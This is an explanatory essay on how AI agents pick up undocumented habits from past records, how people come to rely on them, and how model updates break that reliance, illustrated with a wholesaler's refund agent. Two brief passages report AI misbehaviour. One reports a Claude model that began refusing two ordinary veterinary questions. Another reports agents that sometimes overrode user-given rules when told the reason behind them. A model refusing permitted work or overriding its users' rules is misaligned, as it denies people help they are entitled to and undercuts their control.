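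The comparison has limits. NASA's engineers examined the damage and argued about it in formal reviews, whereas the wholesaler's clerks never reviewed their waiver, and an agent can copy them without any argument. Challenger is also famous because it ended in disaster, so although it shows that a tolerated departure can be fatal, it does not show how often such departures cause harm.

Amazon's recruiting tool is a closer match, because software learned the habit from records. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes programs that an Amazon team had been building since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The programs learned from résumés sent to the company over ten years. By 2015, Amazon had realised that they did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. They marked down résumés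 that contained the word "women's" and those of applicants from certain women's colleges. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman explains that a program that selects résumés like those in its training data will almost inevitably reproduce the existing workforce.

Amazon edited the programs to treat these terms as neutral. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* reports that Amazon had abandoned the tool by early 2017 because it could not rule out other forms of discrimination. Bias may not have been the only reason, since Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) reports that the technology was returning results almost at random.

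Amazon's records had taught its programs a pattern that the company rejected once its staff saw it. An agent that learns from past decisions can also pick up habits its organisation does not endorse, and correcting one visible sign of a habit may leave others in place. Amazon's tool was a scoring program, so its developers had to change the program itself to correct it. With a language model, a business can also write a rule that overrides the examples, provided someone has noticed the habit.

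### Past decisions as precedents

If records mislead agents by omitting the reasons for decisions, one remedy is to store those reasons too. In *AI's trillion-dollar opportunity*, the investors Gupta and Garg (2025) propose that businesses keep "decision traces", records of how people or agents reached decisions. A trace would list the facts they considered, the policy that applied, any exception and who approved it. A "context graph" would link these traces to one another and to the customers, contracts and incidents involved, so an agent could search them for precedents.

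In Gupta and Garg's example, an agent proposes a 20% discount for a customer renewing a contract. Policy caps such discounts at 10% unless someone approves an exception for poor service. The agent finds three serious outages, an unresolved complaint and a similar exception that a vice-president approved the previous quarter. It sends the request to finance, which approves it. An ordinary customer database would record only the 20% discount, while the trace would preserve everything else. They expect businesses to automate more such decisions as precedents build up, and each automated decision to add another trace.

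The main advocates of context graphs have a commercial interest in them. Gupta and Garg work for the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, and their article promotes several start-ups. Much of the practical detail comes from companies selling related software. Gupta and Garg report no test of whether agents make better decisions with context graphs.

FlexRule, which sells a rival product for writing explicit decision rules, objected in January 2026 that the approach turns precedent into policy. In its example, a vice-president gives one customer a 30% discount after a bad experience, and a month later an agent offers the same discount to a similar customer. The consultancy Thoughtworks sees the same problem but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues in *Context graph* (2026) that an agent cannot tell a standing policy from a one-time override unless the record shows where the exception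 came from. Thoughtworks cautiously recommends the approach, rating it as worth assessing.

Both positions imply that a log entry must meet further conditions before it counts as a precedent, and there are at least four of these.

| Element | Question it answers | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Why did someone depart from the rule? | The agent applies the exception where the reason is absent |
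| Authority | Who approved it, and were they entitled to? | A clerk's favour carries as much weight as a director's decision |
| Conditions | Which facts had to hold? | The exception spreads to cases that only look similar |
| Expiry | When does it lapse or need review? | The exception outlasts the circumstances that justified it |

The wholesaler's refund forms contain none of this information about the waiver. An example in *Context Graphs*, by the software company Leena AI, comes much closer. A new employee needs access to company systems before completing the required training. The precedent requires approval from a vice-president or above, limits the employee to reading non-sensitive data for 72 hours, and requires an audit record. If a later request differs in any of these respects, the agent refers it to a person.

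Such records are hard to keep accurate. *We've Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years*, by an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warns that agents will learn from outdated precedents unless someone maintains the records, and that people make many important exceptions in phone calls and hallway conversations. Dadhich (2026), whose company sells memory software for agents, points out in *Agentic Context Management* that when a system stores only a vague paraphrase of what someone said, no later search can recover the missing detail.

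A decision can be fully documented and still be unsound. NASA recorded its waivers and its arguments for accepting the risks of each flight, and Feynman used those records to show how weak the arguments were. Someone still has to compare the stated reason for a decision with what happened later.

It is less clear whether the agent itself should see the reasons. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues measured how far models' refusal rates differed from people's. Without further training, GPT-4o's rates differed by 42.6 percentage points on average. Training on 303 yes-or-no answers per scenario cut the gap to 29.3 points, and training on only 50 answers with explanations cut it to 15.9. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, yes-or-no answers left a smaller gap (16.2 points) than answers with explanations (21.9 points).

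*Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) describes a system that turns users' corrections into short rules for an agent. When each rule came with a one-sentence reason, compliance stayed flat or fell slightly on every model tested. A model given the reason sometimes overrode the rule. Vahdat and Vaezipoor measured compliance with corrections, while DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues measured agreement with human judgement, so the results need not conflict. A business that gives the agent only the rules could still keep the reasons on file for the people who review its precedents.

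### Three hard cases

Suppose nobody at the wholesaler remembers why the clerks began to waive receipts. The managers could ask former clerks or have a language model study the old forms. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that models can learn from experts' decisions and put the tacit knowledge behind them into words. But a model could also invent a plausible reason that no clerk had. Li and Zhao recommend using AI to propose questions and counterexamples that people can check against records, but leaving claims about how the organisation works to people.

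However, the wholesaler only needs a reason that holds now, not the original one. It could ask for receipts on a random sample of small claims for three months and count how many are false. A manager could then adopt the waiver with a limit and a review date, or end it. The agent could reasonably continue the waiver in the meantime, since each mistake costs less than $200 and a sudden change would disrupt sales and finance's plans.

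A shortcut that could cause a large loss calls for a different default. Suppose the wholesaler's policy is to phone suppliers before changing their bank details, but staff have made the last 400 changes on the strength of an email alone. They know of no fraud. If each change carries the same independent probability p of fraud, T changes without fraud give an upper limit on p at confidence level 1 − δ:

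p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/T) ≤ ln(1/δ)/T.

Li and Zhao use this formula for the chance that a new case will reveal a factor missing from an organisation's rules, but it also applies to the chance that a change leads to fraud. For 400 changes without a fraud (T = 400) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the upper limit on that chance is about 0.75%. An agent making 2,000 changes a year could therefore cause up to 15 frauds a year on average without contradicting the staff's clean record. For the 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last launch, the formula gives an upper limit of about 12% on the risk of losing a shuttle on each flight. NASA's management had put that risk at about 1 in 100,000.

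The formula assumes that future cases resemble past ones and that staff detect and report every fraud. Criminals who learn that the agent never phones anyone may send it more false requests. Li and Zhao also warn that permanent records with names attached can discourage people from reporting failures, in which case a practice may look safe because the reports have stopped. The agent should therefore follow the written rule until someone with authority over payments accepts the risk, especially since a phone call takes minutes and the wholesaler might never recover a diverted payment.

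When departments disagree, an agent needs to know whose rule takes priority. Suppose the wholesaler's trade desk waives receipts under $200 but its online shop always asks for them, and one agent serves both. Without further instructions, the agent may follow whichever department's examples are most readily available, as the coding agents did in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system first applies the rule of the person asking, if that person is a party to the disagreement. Otherwise it applies the rule supported by the most corrections, and if there is no majority it applies neither.

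An agent can follow each colleague's wishes on matters of preference, such as which measure of revenue to use in a report. If it did the same with refunds, a customer's treatment could depend on which employee forwarded the claim. Choosing a refund rule by counting corrections would favour the department that corrected the agent most often, whether or not it had authority over refunds.

*Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain* (2026) instead describes storing a conflict as an explicit link between the two claims. An agent with such a record could refer the question to a manager responsible for both departments. The manager might find the difference justified, because trade customers have long account histories and online shoppers often do not. The wholesaler could then write a single rule that includes that condition. If nothing justifies the difference, the manager has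 to choose, which may reopen what Nelson and Winter would call a truce between the departments.

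## When observed behaviour becomes the specification

The wholesaler's sales and finance departments already rely on the receipt waiver, although no document entitles them to and managers are still deciding whether to keep it.

### What counts as a de facto specification

A dependent is any person, procedure, program or other agent whose plans assume a given behaviour. An agent's behaviour is a de facto specification for a particular dependent if three conditions hold:

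1. The agent behaves this way at a fairly steady rate in a recognisable kind of case.
2. The dependent's plans assume the behaviour because of how the agent has actually behaved. Someone may have watched it, or a programmer may have tested software against its output.
3. Nobody with the authority to do so has promised the dependent that the behaviour will continue.

The waiver is a de facto specification for the sales representatives because it meets all three conditions in their case. It is not one for a customer who keeps every receipt, because that customer doesn't rely on the waiver when making plans. Four other terms are easy to confuse with "de facto specification".

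| Term | Meaning | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Default | What a system does when nobody tells it otherwise | How the model would treat a claim without the old forms or any instruction about receipts |
| Promise | A commitment by someone entitled to make it | A contract clause guaranteeing refunds without a receipt, which the wholesaler has never offered |
| Precedent | A past decision that gives a reason for a later one | The $140 claim that a clerk approved on Tuesday |
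| Bug | A departure from a specification | Every refund without a receipt, judged by the written policy |
| De facto specification | Behaviour that a dependent's plans assume without a promise | The waiver, for sales and finance |

A behaviour can fall under more than one of these terms. An auditor who applies the policy is right to call the waiver a bug, and the sales team is also right to treat it as a de facto specification.

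Providers sometimes change defaults that people may have come to rely on. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 says that when developers leave the image-detail setting blank, the model now keeps images at their original size by default, up to about 10.2 million pixels. A program that leaves the setting blank could therefore process much more data per image than its developer planned for.

A model's behaviour can also change while its provider keeps a promise not to alter the model. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, the name developers use to request a particular version. Yet *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a Claude model under one such ID began refusing two veterinary questions. Over the same period, one measured component of the model's bias halved, while another did not change. The paper suggests that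 the cause was the software that runs the model for customers, which can change while the ID stays the same.

### Hyrum's Law

Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models. Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, spent years changing low-level code that many other programs used, and found that even simple changes caused failures in distant systems. Titus Winters named the resulting observation Hyrum's Law. Once an interface (the point where one program uses another) has enough users, each of its observable behaviours will have somebody depending on it, whatever the developers promised in the documentation.

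A classic example is the map, a structure that stores pairs such as customers' names and their balances. The documentation may promise no particular order when a program reads all the pairs, but if the order stays the same for years, programmers will write code that works only with that order. The designers of the programming language Go made the order vary at random so that nobody could rely on it.

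Hyrum's Law is a rule of thumb, and it doesn't specify how many users are enough. In *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, Feathers applies it to systems of all kinds, not only software. Feathers points out that users complain when something they rely on breaks, and their complaints can force developers to keep behaviour they never wanted to support.

The wholesaler's agent has far fewer users than Google's code, so it may have many behaviours that nobody depends on. But a software interface usually comes with documentation that separates what its developers promise from what the software merely happens to do. The wholesaler gave its agent a single instruction, to settle claims in line with past cases, so it has promised almost none of what the agent does.

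### How reliance forms

For an agent, the path from an open instruction to a de facto specification has four steps:

1. The instructions leave much of the agent's behaviour open.
2. The model fills the gaps in a regular way.
3. Other people observe the regularity.
4. They arrange their work around it.

If all four hold, a behaviour that nobody chose ends up doing the work of a specification.

Engineers call the first step underspecification. It means leaving out requirements that matter, so that several inconsistent behaviours all satisfy the instructions. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt for a travel adviser that sets a friendly tone and rules out making bookings, but does not mention visas. An itinerary for China satisfies this prompt whether or not it includes a reminder to get a visa.

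To find out what models do with such gaps, Yang and colleagues compiled 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements and omitted the other ten. Scripts and a language model checked the outputs against all 20. A human reviewer agreed with the automated checks about 96% of the time.

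The researchers tested Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and o3-mini, which date from 2024 and early 2025. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for formatting requirements and 22.9% for requirements that apply only to some requests, such as a warning about bad weather. On average, models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt left it out.

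The 41.1% probably understates how consistently the models behaved, because it counts only requirements they met. A model that never mentions visas is also consistent, so a travel agent could learn to add the reminder by hand.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, measured how consistently models respond to flawed instructions. Three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, each made ten attempts at programming exercises whose descriptions were deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. On one set of 378 short exercises, all ten programs behaved identically in tests for 50.3% to 73.0% of the exercises, depending on the model and the type of flaw. The programs often shared the same wrong behaviour. One exercise, which was unclear even in its original form, asked for the largest value in a list that mixed numbers with text. Claude's programs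 repeatedly returned the largest number of any kind, but the exercise's author had wanted the largest whole number.

This regularity depends on the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that how often a model met a requirement varied more than twice as much between prompts when the requirement was unstated as when it was stated. If someone at the wholesaler added a line about politeness to the prompt, it could therefore change how the agent treats receipts.

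Behaviour also depends on the version of the model. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o, all from 2024, and three of Llama 3. Most updates left a given behaviour unchanged or improved it, but performance fell in 22.9% of cases. Drops of more than 20% affected 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The August version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that readers could easily skim. When the researchers later added two tasks, health advice and lesson planning, performance was again more likely to deteriorate on unstated requirements (4.3%, against 2.3% for stated ones).

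Newer models also change between versions, by very different amounts. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models rate how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. They kept the prompt fixed and counted how many ratings matched a human's before an update but not after it. With a simple prompt, 28.0% of ratings stopped matching when GPT-4o Mini was replaced by GPT-5 Mini, but only 2.3% did when Gemini 3.7 Flash was replaced by 3.8 Flash. (The paper describes the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct ratings, but its accuracy figures only fit a share of all ratings.) With a more structured prompt, the figure for the GPT update was 11.5%.

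*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports a larger shift in a task where the model has to decide how strict to be. Given the same prompt and the same 24 research papers, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended accepting 95% and Claude Opus 5.5 only 21%. A conference that had planned its programme around the older model's leniency would have had far too few papers after switching to the newer one. Neither of these 2026 studies compares stated with unstated requirements across updates, so the evidence that unstated ones are about twice as fragile still comes from older models.

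There is less evidence that people observe such regularities and arrange their work around them. Users form a working belief about an agent, or mental model, from what they see it do, but Yang and colleagues did not study users. Providers' documentation gives some indirect support. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists "behavior changes" separately from "breaking changes" to the interface. One behaviour change affects developers who set a low limit on response length. The limit covers the model's reasoning as well as its answer, so a developer might have added an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating". Claude Fable 5.1 usually complied, but Claude Fable 5.2 often reasons anyway and can reach the limit before it has written any answer.

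Anthropic does not report how many developers did this, but it evidently thought some had. Those developers' programs would have depended on something the older model usually did.

### Reliance on an agent that varies

Go's designers stopped programmers from relying on the iteration order of a map by randomising it. The output of language models is also partly random, so an agent's behaviour might seem too variable for anyone to rely on.

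This would work only if the agent treated identical claims very differently, and measurements of single answers suggest that models usually vary less than that. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites tests of 2023 models by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which repeated answers from the same version differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. When Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini models three times at their least random setting, the share of correct ratings varied by less than 0.1 percentage points. An agent that works through many steps may vary more, because an early difference can change every later step.

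More importantly, people can rely on a rate. Suppose 1,000 customers a month make a small claim without a receipt, and the agent pays each one with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. It will pay 900 claims in an average month, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 9.5.

In about 95% of months, the number of paid claims will therefore fall between 881 and 919. The finance department can budget for that range, although each customer still has a one in ten chance of being refused. A sales representative who tells customers they will "almost always" get their money back is relying on the same rate.

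The calculation assumes that each decision is independent. A new version of the model breaks this assumption because it can change the odds for every customer at once. If the new version paid only half of these claims, the monthly total would drop to about 500. A tolerance wide enough for random variation would not protect finance against such a shift.

Engineers can also write rates and tolerances into a formal specification. Bhardwaj (2026) proposes agent contracts that set out preconditions, rules that must always hold, governance policies and ways to recover from a violation. Compliance is a matter of degree, defined by a probability, a tolerance and a limit on recovery. The wholesaler could, for example, require the share of waived receipts to stay within three points of 90% in 19 weeks out of 20, and to return to that range within a week if it strays. The finance department already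 budgets as if such a requirement existed, but nobody has agreed to one.

### The limits of writing everything down

The wholesaler might hope to avoid unplanned reliance by stating every requirement in advance. It would first have to know what the requirements are. A reviewer who reads the agent's decisions will discover a missing requirement only on reaching a case where it applies, the agent violates it and the reviewer notices. If cases are independent, Yang and colleagues calculate that finding the requirement with probability s takes

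N = log(1 − s) / log(1 − r × v × n)

cases, where r is the share of cases to which the requirement applies, v is how often the agent violates it there, and n is the chance that the reviewer notices a violation.

The agent may not have learned the clerks' caution about new accounts. Suppose 2% of claims come from new accounts, the agent always pays them without question, and a reviewer who reads one of these claims notices the problem half the time. The reviewer would have to read 299 claims to have a 95% chance of discovering that the caution is missing. After an update, someone might have to repeat the review.

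Stating many requirements at once also makes models less likely to follow each of them. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, such as asking for a code explanation that beginners could follow and asking for a description of how the code handles errors. Models also met other requirements less often without any obvious conflict.

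Later tests have found the same problem in newer models. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 constraints at a time. Once there were seven constraints, even the strongest model satisfied all of them in fewer than half of its attempts. This is a demanding measure, since a model with an independent 90% chance of satisfying each constraint would satisfy all seven only 48% of the time.

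*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) reports that models followed about 96% of instructions when given only one, but with twenty the rate fell to 60% for a Claude Sonnet model, 43% for a Gemini model and 20% for GPT-5-mini. No error message appeared when a model dropped an instruction, so users would find out only by checking the output.

How people arrange instructions affects how well models follow them. According to *Instruction Capacity* (2026), repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restores compliance to 90–100%. *LIFT* (2026) finds that constraints elsewhere in a long document only mildly affect the best models if no section contains more constraints than before. Long lists of requirements may therefore become less of a problem as models improve and people learn to organise them.

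Another option is to choose which requirements to state. Yang and colleagues built a search program that tries different combinations of requirements in the prompt and keeps the one with which the model meets the most requirements, whether the prompt states them or not. Starting from prompts with 19 requirements, it raised Llama 3.3's average score by 3.8 percentage points and shortened the prompts by 41% to 45%. Most of the improvement came from product descriptions, where the score rose from 83.5% to 92.2%. The gain was less than two points on the other two tasks. A second program, which mainly reorganised and merged the requirements, gained 5.8 points.

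Other studies confirm that the choice of details matters, although more detail is not always better. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) presents a method for finding what users should include for a given task, and following its guidelines improved performance by 15% to 82% on average. But *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) identifies 47 programming problems on which several models consistently did better after researchers made the description vaguer.

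As Anthropic describes in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), it removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models without a measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The old prompt told the agent to write no comments in code by default, while the new one tells it to match the surrounding code, including how heavily that code is commented. This suits customers with different preferences, but makes the agent's behaviour depend more on what it finds in each customer's files.

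If a prompt leaves out requirements that the model already meets, a later version of the model may stop meeting them. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a full list of requirements and testing all of them at every update, whether or not they appear in the prompt. A business can then have a long specification and still give its agent short instructions. The list still won't include requirements that no one has thought of.

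Model versions can behave very differently even when a requirement is stated. In the test with the 24 research papers, the researchers also told the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted and that they should rate papers accordingly. Opus 4.6 still accepted 92%, and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

### A legal comparison: course of performance

Courts face a related question when the parties to a contract have repeatedly acted in a way that its text does not settle. In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states enact for themselves, contains a test for this. In the New York version, published as New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade*, conduct under a contract counts as a "course of performance" if it meets two conditions:

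1. The contract involves repeated occasions for one party to perform.
2. The other party knows what the performance is like, has an opportunity to object, and accepts it or raises no objection.

Such conduct helps establish what the agreement means, and it can supplement or qualify the written terms. If the conduct cannot reasonably be reconciled with an express term, the express term prevails, but the conduct can still be evidence that a party waived the term or agreed to modify it.

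Suppose a chain of cafés has a two-year supply contract with a wholesaler that requires a receipt for every return. The chain makes 30 claims without receipts, and the wholesaler's AI agent pays them all. If the wholesaler refuses the next claim, it can point to the written term. The chain can reply that the 30 payments show the wholesaler waived it. The outcome might depend on whether the wholesaler knew what its agent was doing, and the section does not cover when a company counts as knowing what its software has done.

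The legal test depends largely on the party that could have objected, whereas a de facto specification depends only on the people who rely on the behaviour, so it can form even if the wholesaler has no idea what its agent is doing. The sales representatives are not parties to the cafés' contract and could not use the waiver as one of its terms, but they still make promises to customers that depend on it.

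The wholesaler could state on every refund notice that it has waived the receipt as a courtesy and may require one next time. This objection would weaken the cafés' legal argument, because the wholesaler would no longer have accepted the practice in silence. But customers who kept getting their money might still stop keeping receipts, much as Hyrum's Law predicts.

### Borderline cases

People can come to rely on a fault. Suppose the refund agent always leaves out the 8% sales tax, and a clerk adds it to each refund before payment. Nobody wants the agent to make this mistake, but the clerk's procedure depends on it. If an update corrects the agent and the clerk keeps adding the tax, a customer who is owed $108 will receive $116.64. The omission is therefore both a bug and a de facto specification for the clerk's procedure. If the clerk instead checked each refund and added the tax only where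 it was missing, the procedure would work both before and after the update.

Many prompts written for older models tell the model to check its work before finishing. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises developers to remove these instructions because Opus 5 checks its work without being told. Leaving them in makes the model check too much, which raises the cost without improving the result.

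A behaviour that nobody has noticed can still be a de facto specification if something depends on it. Suppose the agent handles the claims in each batch in alphabetical order of the customers' names. No dependent's plans assume this order, so it is not a de facto specification. But suppose the agent also happens to put the refund amount on the first line of every message, and the accounting program reads the amount from there. The programmer tested the program on real messages and, because it worked, never thought about the first line. The position of the refund amount is a de facto specification because the program works only as long as the agent keeps to it, even though nobody at the wholesaler is aware of it.

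Model updates can change such details. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that some Claude versions added explanatory text when asked only for code, and that Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of data. A person would probably ignore either change, but a program written for the old format could fail.

The last case is a behaviour with a single dependent. One of the wholesaler's accountants, and nobody else, relies on the agent settling every claim on the day it arrives, because the spreadsheet she uses to close the monthly books assumes it. Hyrum's Law concerns systems with many users, but a de facto specification by definition needs only one dependent, so same-day settlement counts as one. The number of dependents mainly affects how hard the behaviour is to change. If the wholesaler knows about this spreadsheet, it only has to ask one accountant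 to adjust it.

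## How users learn what an agent does, and what happens when it changes

The accountant whose spreadsheet assumes same-day settlement has no documentation of when the agent settles claims. She has seen it settle them on the day they arrive and expects that to continue. This expectation is part of her mental model, which is her working belief about the agent. A good mental model saves work because the user can check only the cases the agent tends to get wrong. But if a new version makes different mistakes, the same mental model can lead the user to check the wrong cases.

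### How a mental model forms

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describe how people work with a system that gives them advice as a cycle of four steps:

1. A case arrives.
2. The system recommends an action, which may be wrong.
3. The user accepts the recommendation or does something else.
4. The user sees how the decision turned out.

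Over many cycles, the user builds a mental model of when to trust the system. In its simplest form, this model is a function m(x) that is true if the user trusts the system on case x and false otherwise. Suppose the wholesaler has kept a few clerks to check its refund agent, and they have noticed that it mishandles claims in foreign currencies. Their m(x) is false for those claims and true for all others.

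This kind of learning depends on the fourth step, and many jobs provide little feedback. A customer whose claim the agent wrongly refuses will probably complain, but one who receives too much money may say nothing. The clerks would then learn about wrongful refusals sooner than about overpayments.

Bansal and colleagues report that people find it easier to learn where a system errs when few features define the problem cases and the system always fails on them. According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a user who sees an AI system fail at one task may become more sceptical of it in later tasks, even quite different ones. A clerk who has found several currency errors in the agent's work might start to doubt its letters to customers.

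Explaining how a system works may not help users catch its mistakes. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing tools to write a cover letter with one. The assistant offered up to five suggestions at a time, and the researchers had it insert a spelling or grammar mistake into two of them at random. Half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it produced its suggestions.

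People who had seen the longer video understood the assistant better, but their letters contained more language errors per word (a difference of 0.67 standard deviations). They also accepted more of the faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. The two groups' letters were about equally good in relevance, flow and tone. Rismani and colleagues suggest that knowing more about the assistant may have led people to trust it too much.

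This evidence is tentative. A pilot with eight people had pointed the other way, and only 42% of those who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others. A further analysis found no sign that this imbalance explained the errors participants accepted, but with such a small group it could easily have missed an effect. The assistant also ran on a version of GPT-3.5, which is now several years old. Because its mistakes were random, no mental model could have helped participants decide which suggestions to check, so they had to read every one.

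### How a better system can produce worse decisions

Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will need to return to hospital. It is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor does not know this, so she keeps accepting those predictions and may make worse decisions than before.

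To test whether this happens, the researchers paid online workers to play a game that involved sorting objects into defective and not defective with the help of an AI assistant called Marvin. The correct answers were random, so the workers could not get better at the task itself. They could only learn to predict when Marvin would be wrong, for example whenever an object was both blue and square. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's recommendation or choose "compute", which always gave the correct answer but earned nothing.

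| | Accept | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Marvin is right | +$0.04 | $0 |
| Marvin is wrong | −$0.16 | $0 |

Marvin was right 80% of the time at first. A worker who always accepted its advice would therefore earn an average of

0.8 × $0.04 − 0.2 × $0.16 = $0

per object, the same as a worker who always chose "compute". A worker who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would earn 0.8 × $0.04 = $0.032. The payments thus rewarded only the workers' mental models.

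Each worker saw 150 objects. After 75, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85% for three groups of workers. For one group, Marvin still made mistakes only on the same kind of object, but less often. For another, it made mistakes on a narrower set of objects, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares. The third group received an incompatible update, which caused Marvin to make mistakes on objects it had previously judged correctly. For comparison, the researchers measured how workers did without any update.

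Workers who received the incompatible update did worse than those who kept the less accurate assistant, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors. Their performance dropped when the update arrived and later stabilised. Compatible updates improved workers' results. The paper graphs the results but does not state the number of workers or the size of the differences.

The payments suggest how large the loss could be. In the worst case, all of Marvin's new errors would fall on objects that the worker had learned to trust. The worker would still accept 80% of recommendations, but 15 percentage points of these would now be wrong. Average earnings would fall from 3.2 cents per object to

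0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents

until the worker noticed. If a wrong acceptance cost only 4 cents, earnings would fall to 2.0 cents. The heavy penalty, which the researchers chose to imitate high-stakes work, therefore makes the harm larger but does not create it.

### Compatible updates and the compatibility score

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to users. Let h₁ be the old version of a system and h₂ the new one, and let A(x, u) be true if u is a correct action for case x. An update is locally compatible with one user's mental model m if, for every case x,

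[m(x) and A(x, h₁(x))] ⇒ A(x, h₂(x)).

In words, wherever this user trusted the system and it was right, it must still be right. An update is globally compatible if, for every x,

A(x, h₁(x)) ⇒ A(x, h₂(x)),

which means that the new version makes no new errors at all. A globally compatible update is locally compatible with every possible mental model, so a provider with many customers could aim for it without knowing what each of them believes.

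Few real updates meet that standard. The compatibility score measures how close an update comes:

C(h₁, h₂) = (number of cases both versions get right) / (number of cases the old version gets right).

A score of 1 means the new version makes no new errors, and a score of 0 means it fails on everything the old version got right.

Suppose the wholesaler receives 1,000 refund requests, of which 100 are in foreign currencies. The old agent gets exactly those 100 wrong, and the clerks check only those and correct them all. The new agent gets 940 requests right, but these include only 855 of the 900 that the old agent got right.

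| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in total | 100 | 60 |
| Errors among the 100 requests that clerks check | 100 | 15 |
| Errors among the 900 requests that nobody checks | 0 | 45 |

The compatibility score is 855/900 = 0.95. The new agent makes 40% fewer errors, but 45 now pass unchecked where none did before, and 85 of the clerks' 100 checks are on requests the agent handled correctly. If the new agent were right on the same number of requests but had a score of 1, all 60 of its errors would be among the foreign-currency requests, and the clerks would catch every one.

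Real clerks would miss some errors even before the update. Suppose they missed a share u of the old agent's 100 errors and still miss the same share of the 15 remaining foreign-currency errors. The number of uncaught errors then changes from 100u to 45 + 15u, so the more accurate agent lets more errors reach customers if u is below 45/85, or about 53%.

The harm also depends on who is checking. If all 45 new errors concern claims from new accounts, a cautious clerk who has always checked those claims as well would catch the errors. The update is then locally compatible with her mental model, though not globally compatible.

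The score leaves out some of the trouble an update can cause. It gives the same weight to a $5 error and a $5,000 one. It also covers only cases that the old version got right, so it would not fall if an update began adding the sales tax that a clerk had learned to add by hand. The score would also depend on whether the wholesaler judged the two versions by its written policy or by its clerks' practice.

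### Training a new version to avoid new errors

Developers usually train a model to reduce its errors overall, regardless of which cases the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues tested how this affects compatibility between versions. They trained simple models to predict whether convicts would reoffend, borrowers would default and hospital patients would die, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The models trained on more data always performed better, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, meaning that they failed on between 24% and 60% of the cases the old models had got right. Most updates change a model less than this increase in data did, so their scores may be higher.

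The proposed remedy adds a penalty for new errors to the quantity that training tries to minimise. For a yes-or-no prediction, let y be 1 if the correct answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and let p be the probability that the new model gives to yes. The ordinary loss is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

which grows as the model puts less probability on the correct answer. (The published formula omits the minus sign.) The penalty, called dissonance, is

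D = 1(h₁(x) = y) × L,

where the first factor is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training then minimises

L_c = L + λD,

where the developer chooses the weight λ. On a case that the old model got right, the loss becomes (1 + λ)L, and on every other case it stays at L. With λ = 2, a mistake on a case the old model got right therefore counts three times as much as the same mistake elsewhere.

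Raising λ made the new models more compatible. Performance fell little at first, but more noticeably beyond a certain point. Two alternative penalties, which rewarded the new model for matching the old one's probabilities, worked less well. One of them led the new model to reproduce the old model's mistakes too. A follow-up, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), adapts the penalty to individual users to improve the trade-off between compatibility and performance.

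Developers face a similar trade-off when they expand the decisions a model can make, such as letting an agent offer store credit when it could previously only approve or refuse a refund. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) finds that new errors on old cases are most likely when the number of categories grows, and warns that protecting the old categories can leave a model worse at the new ones.

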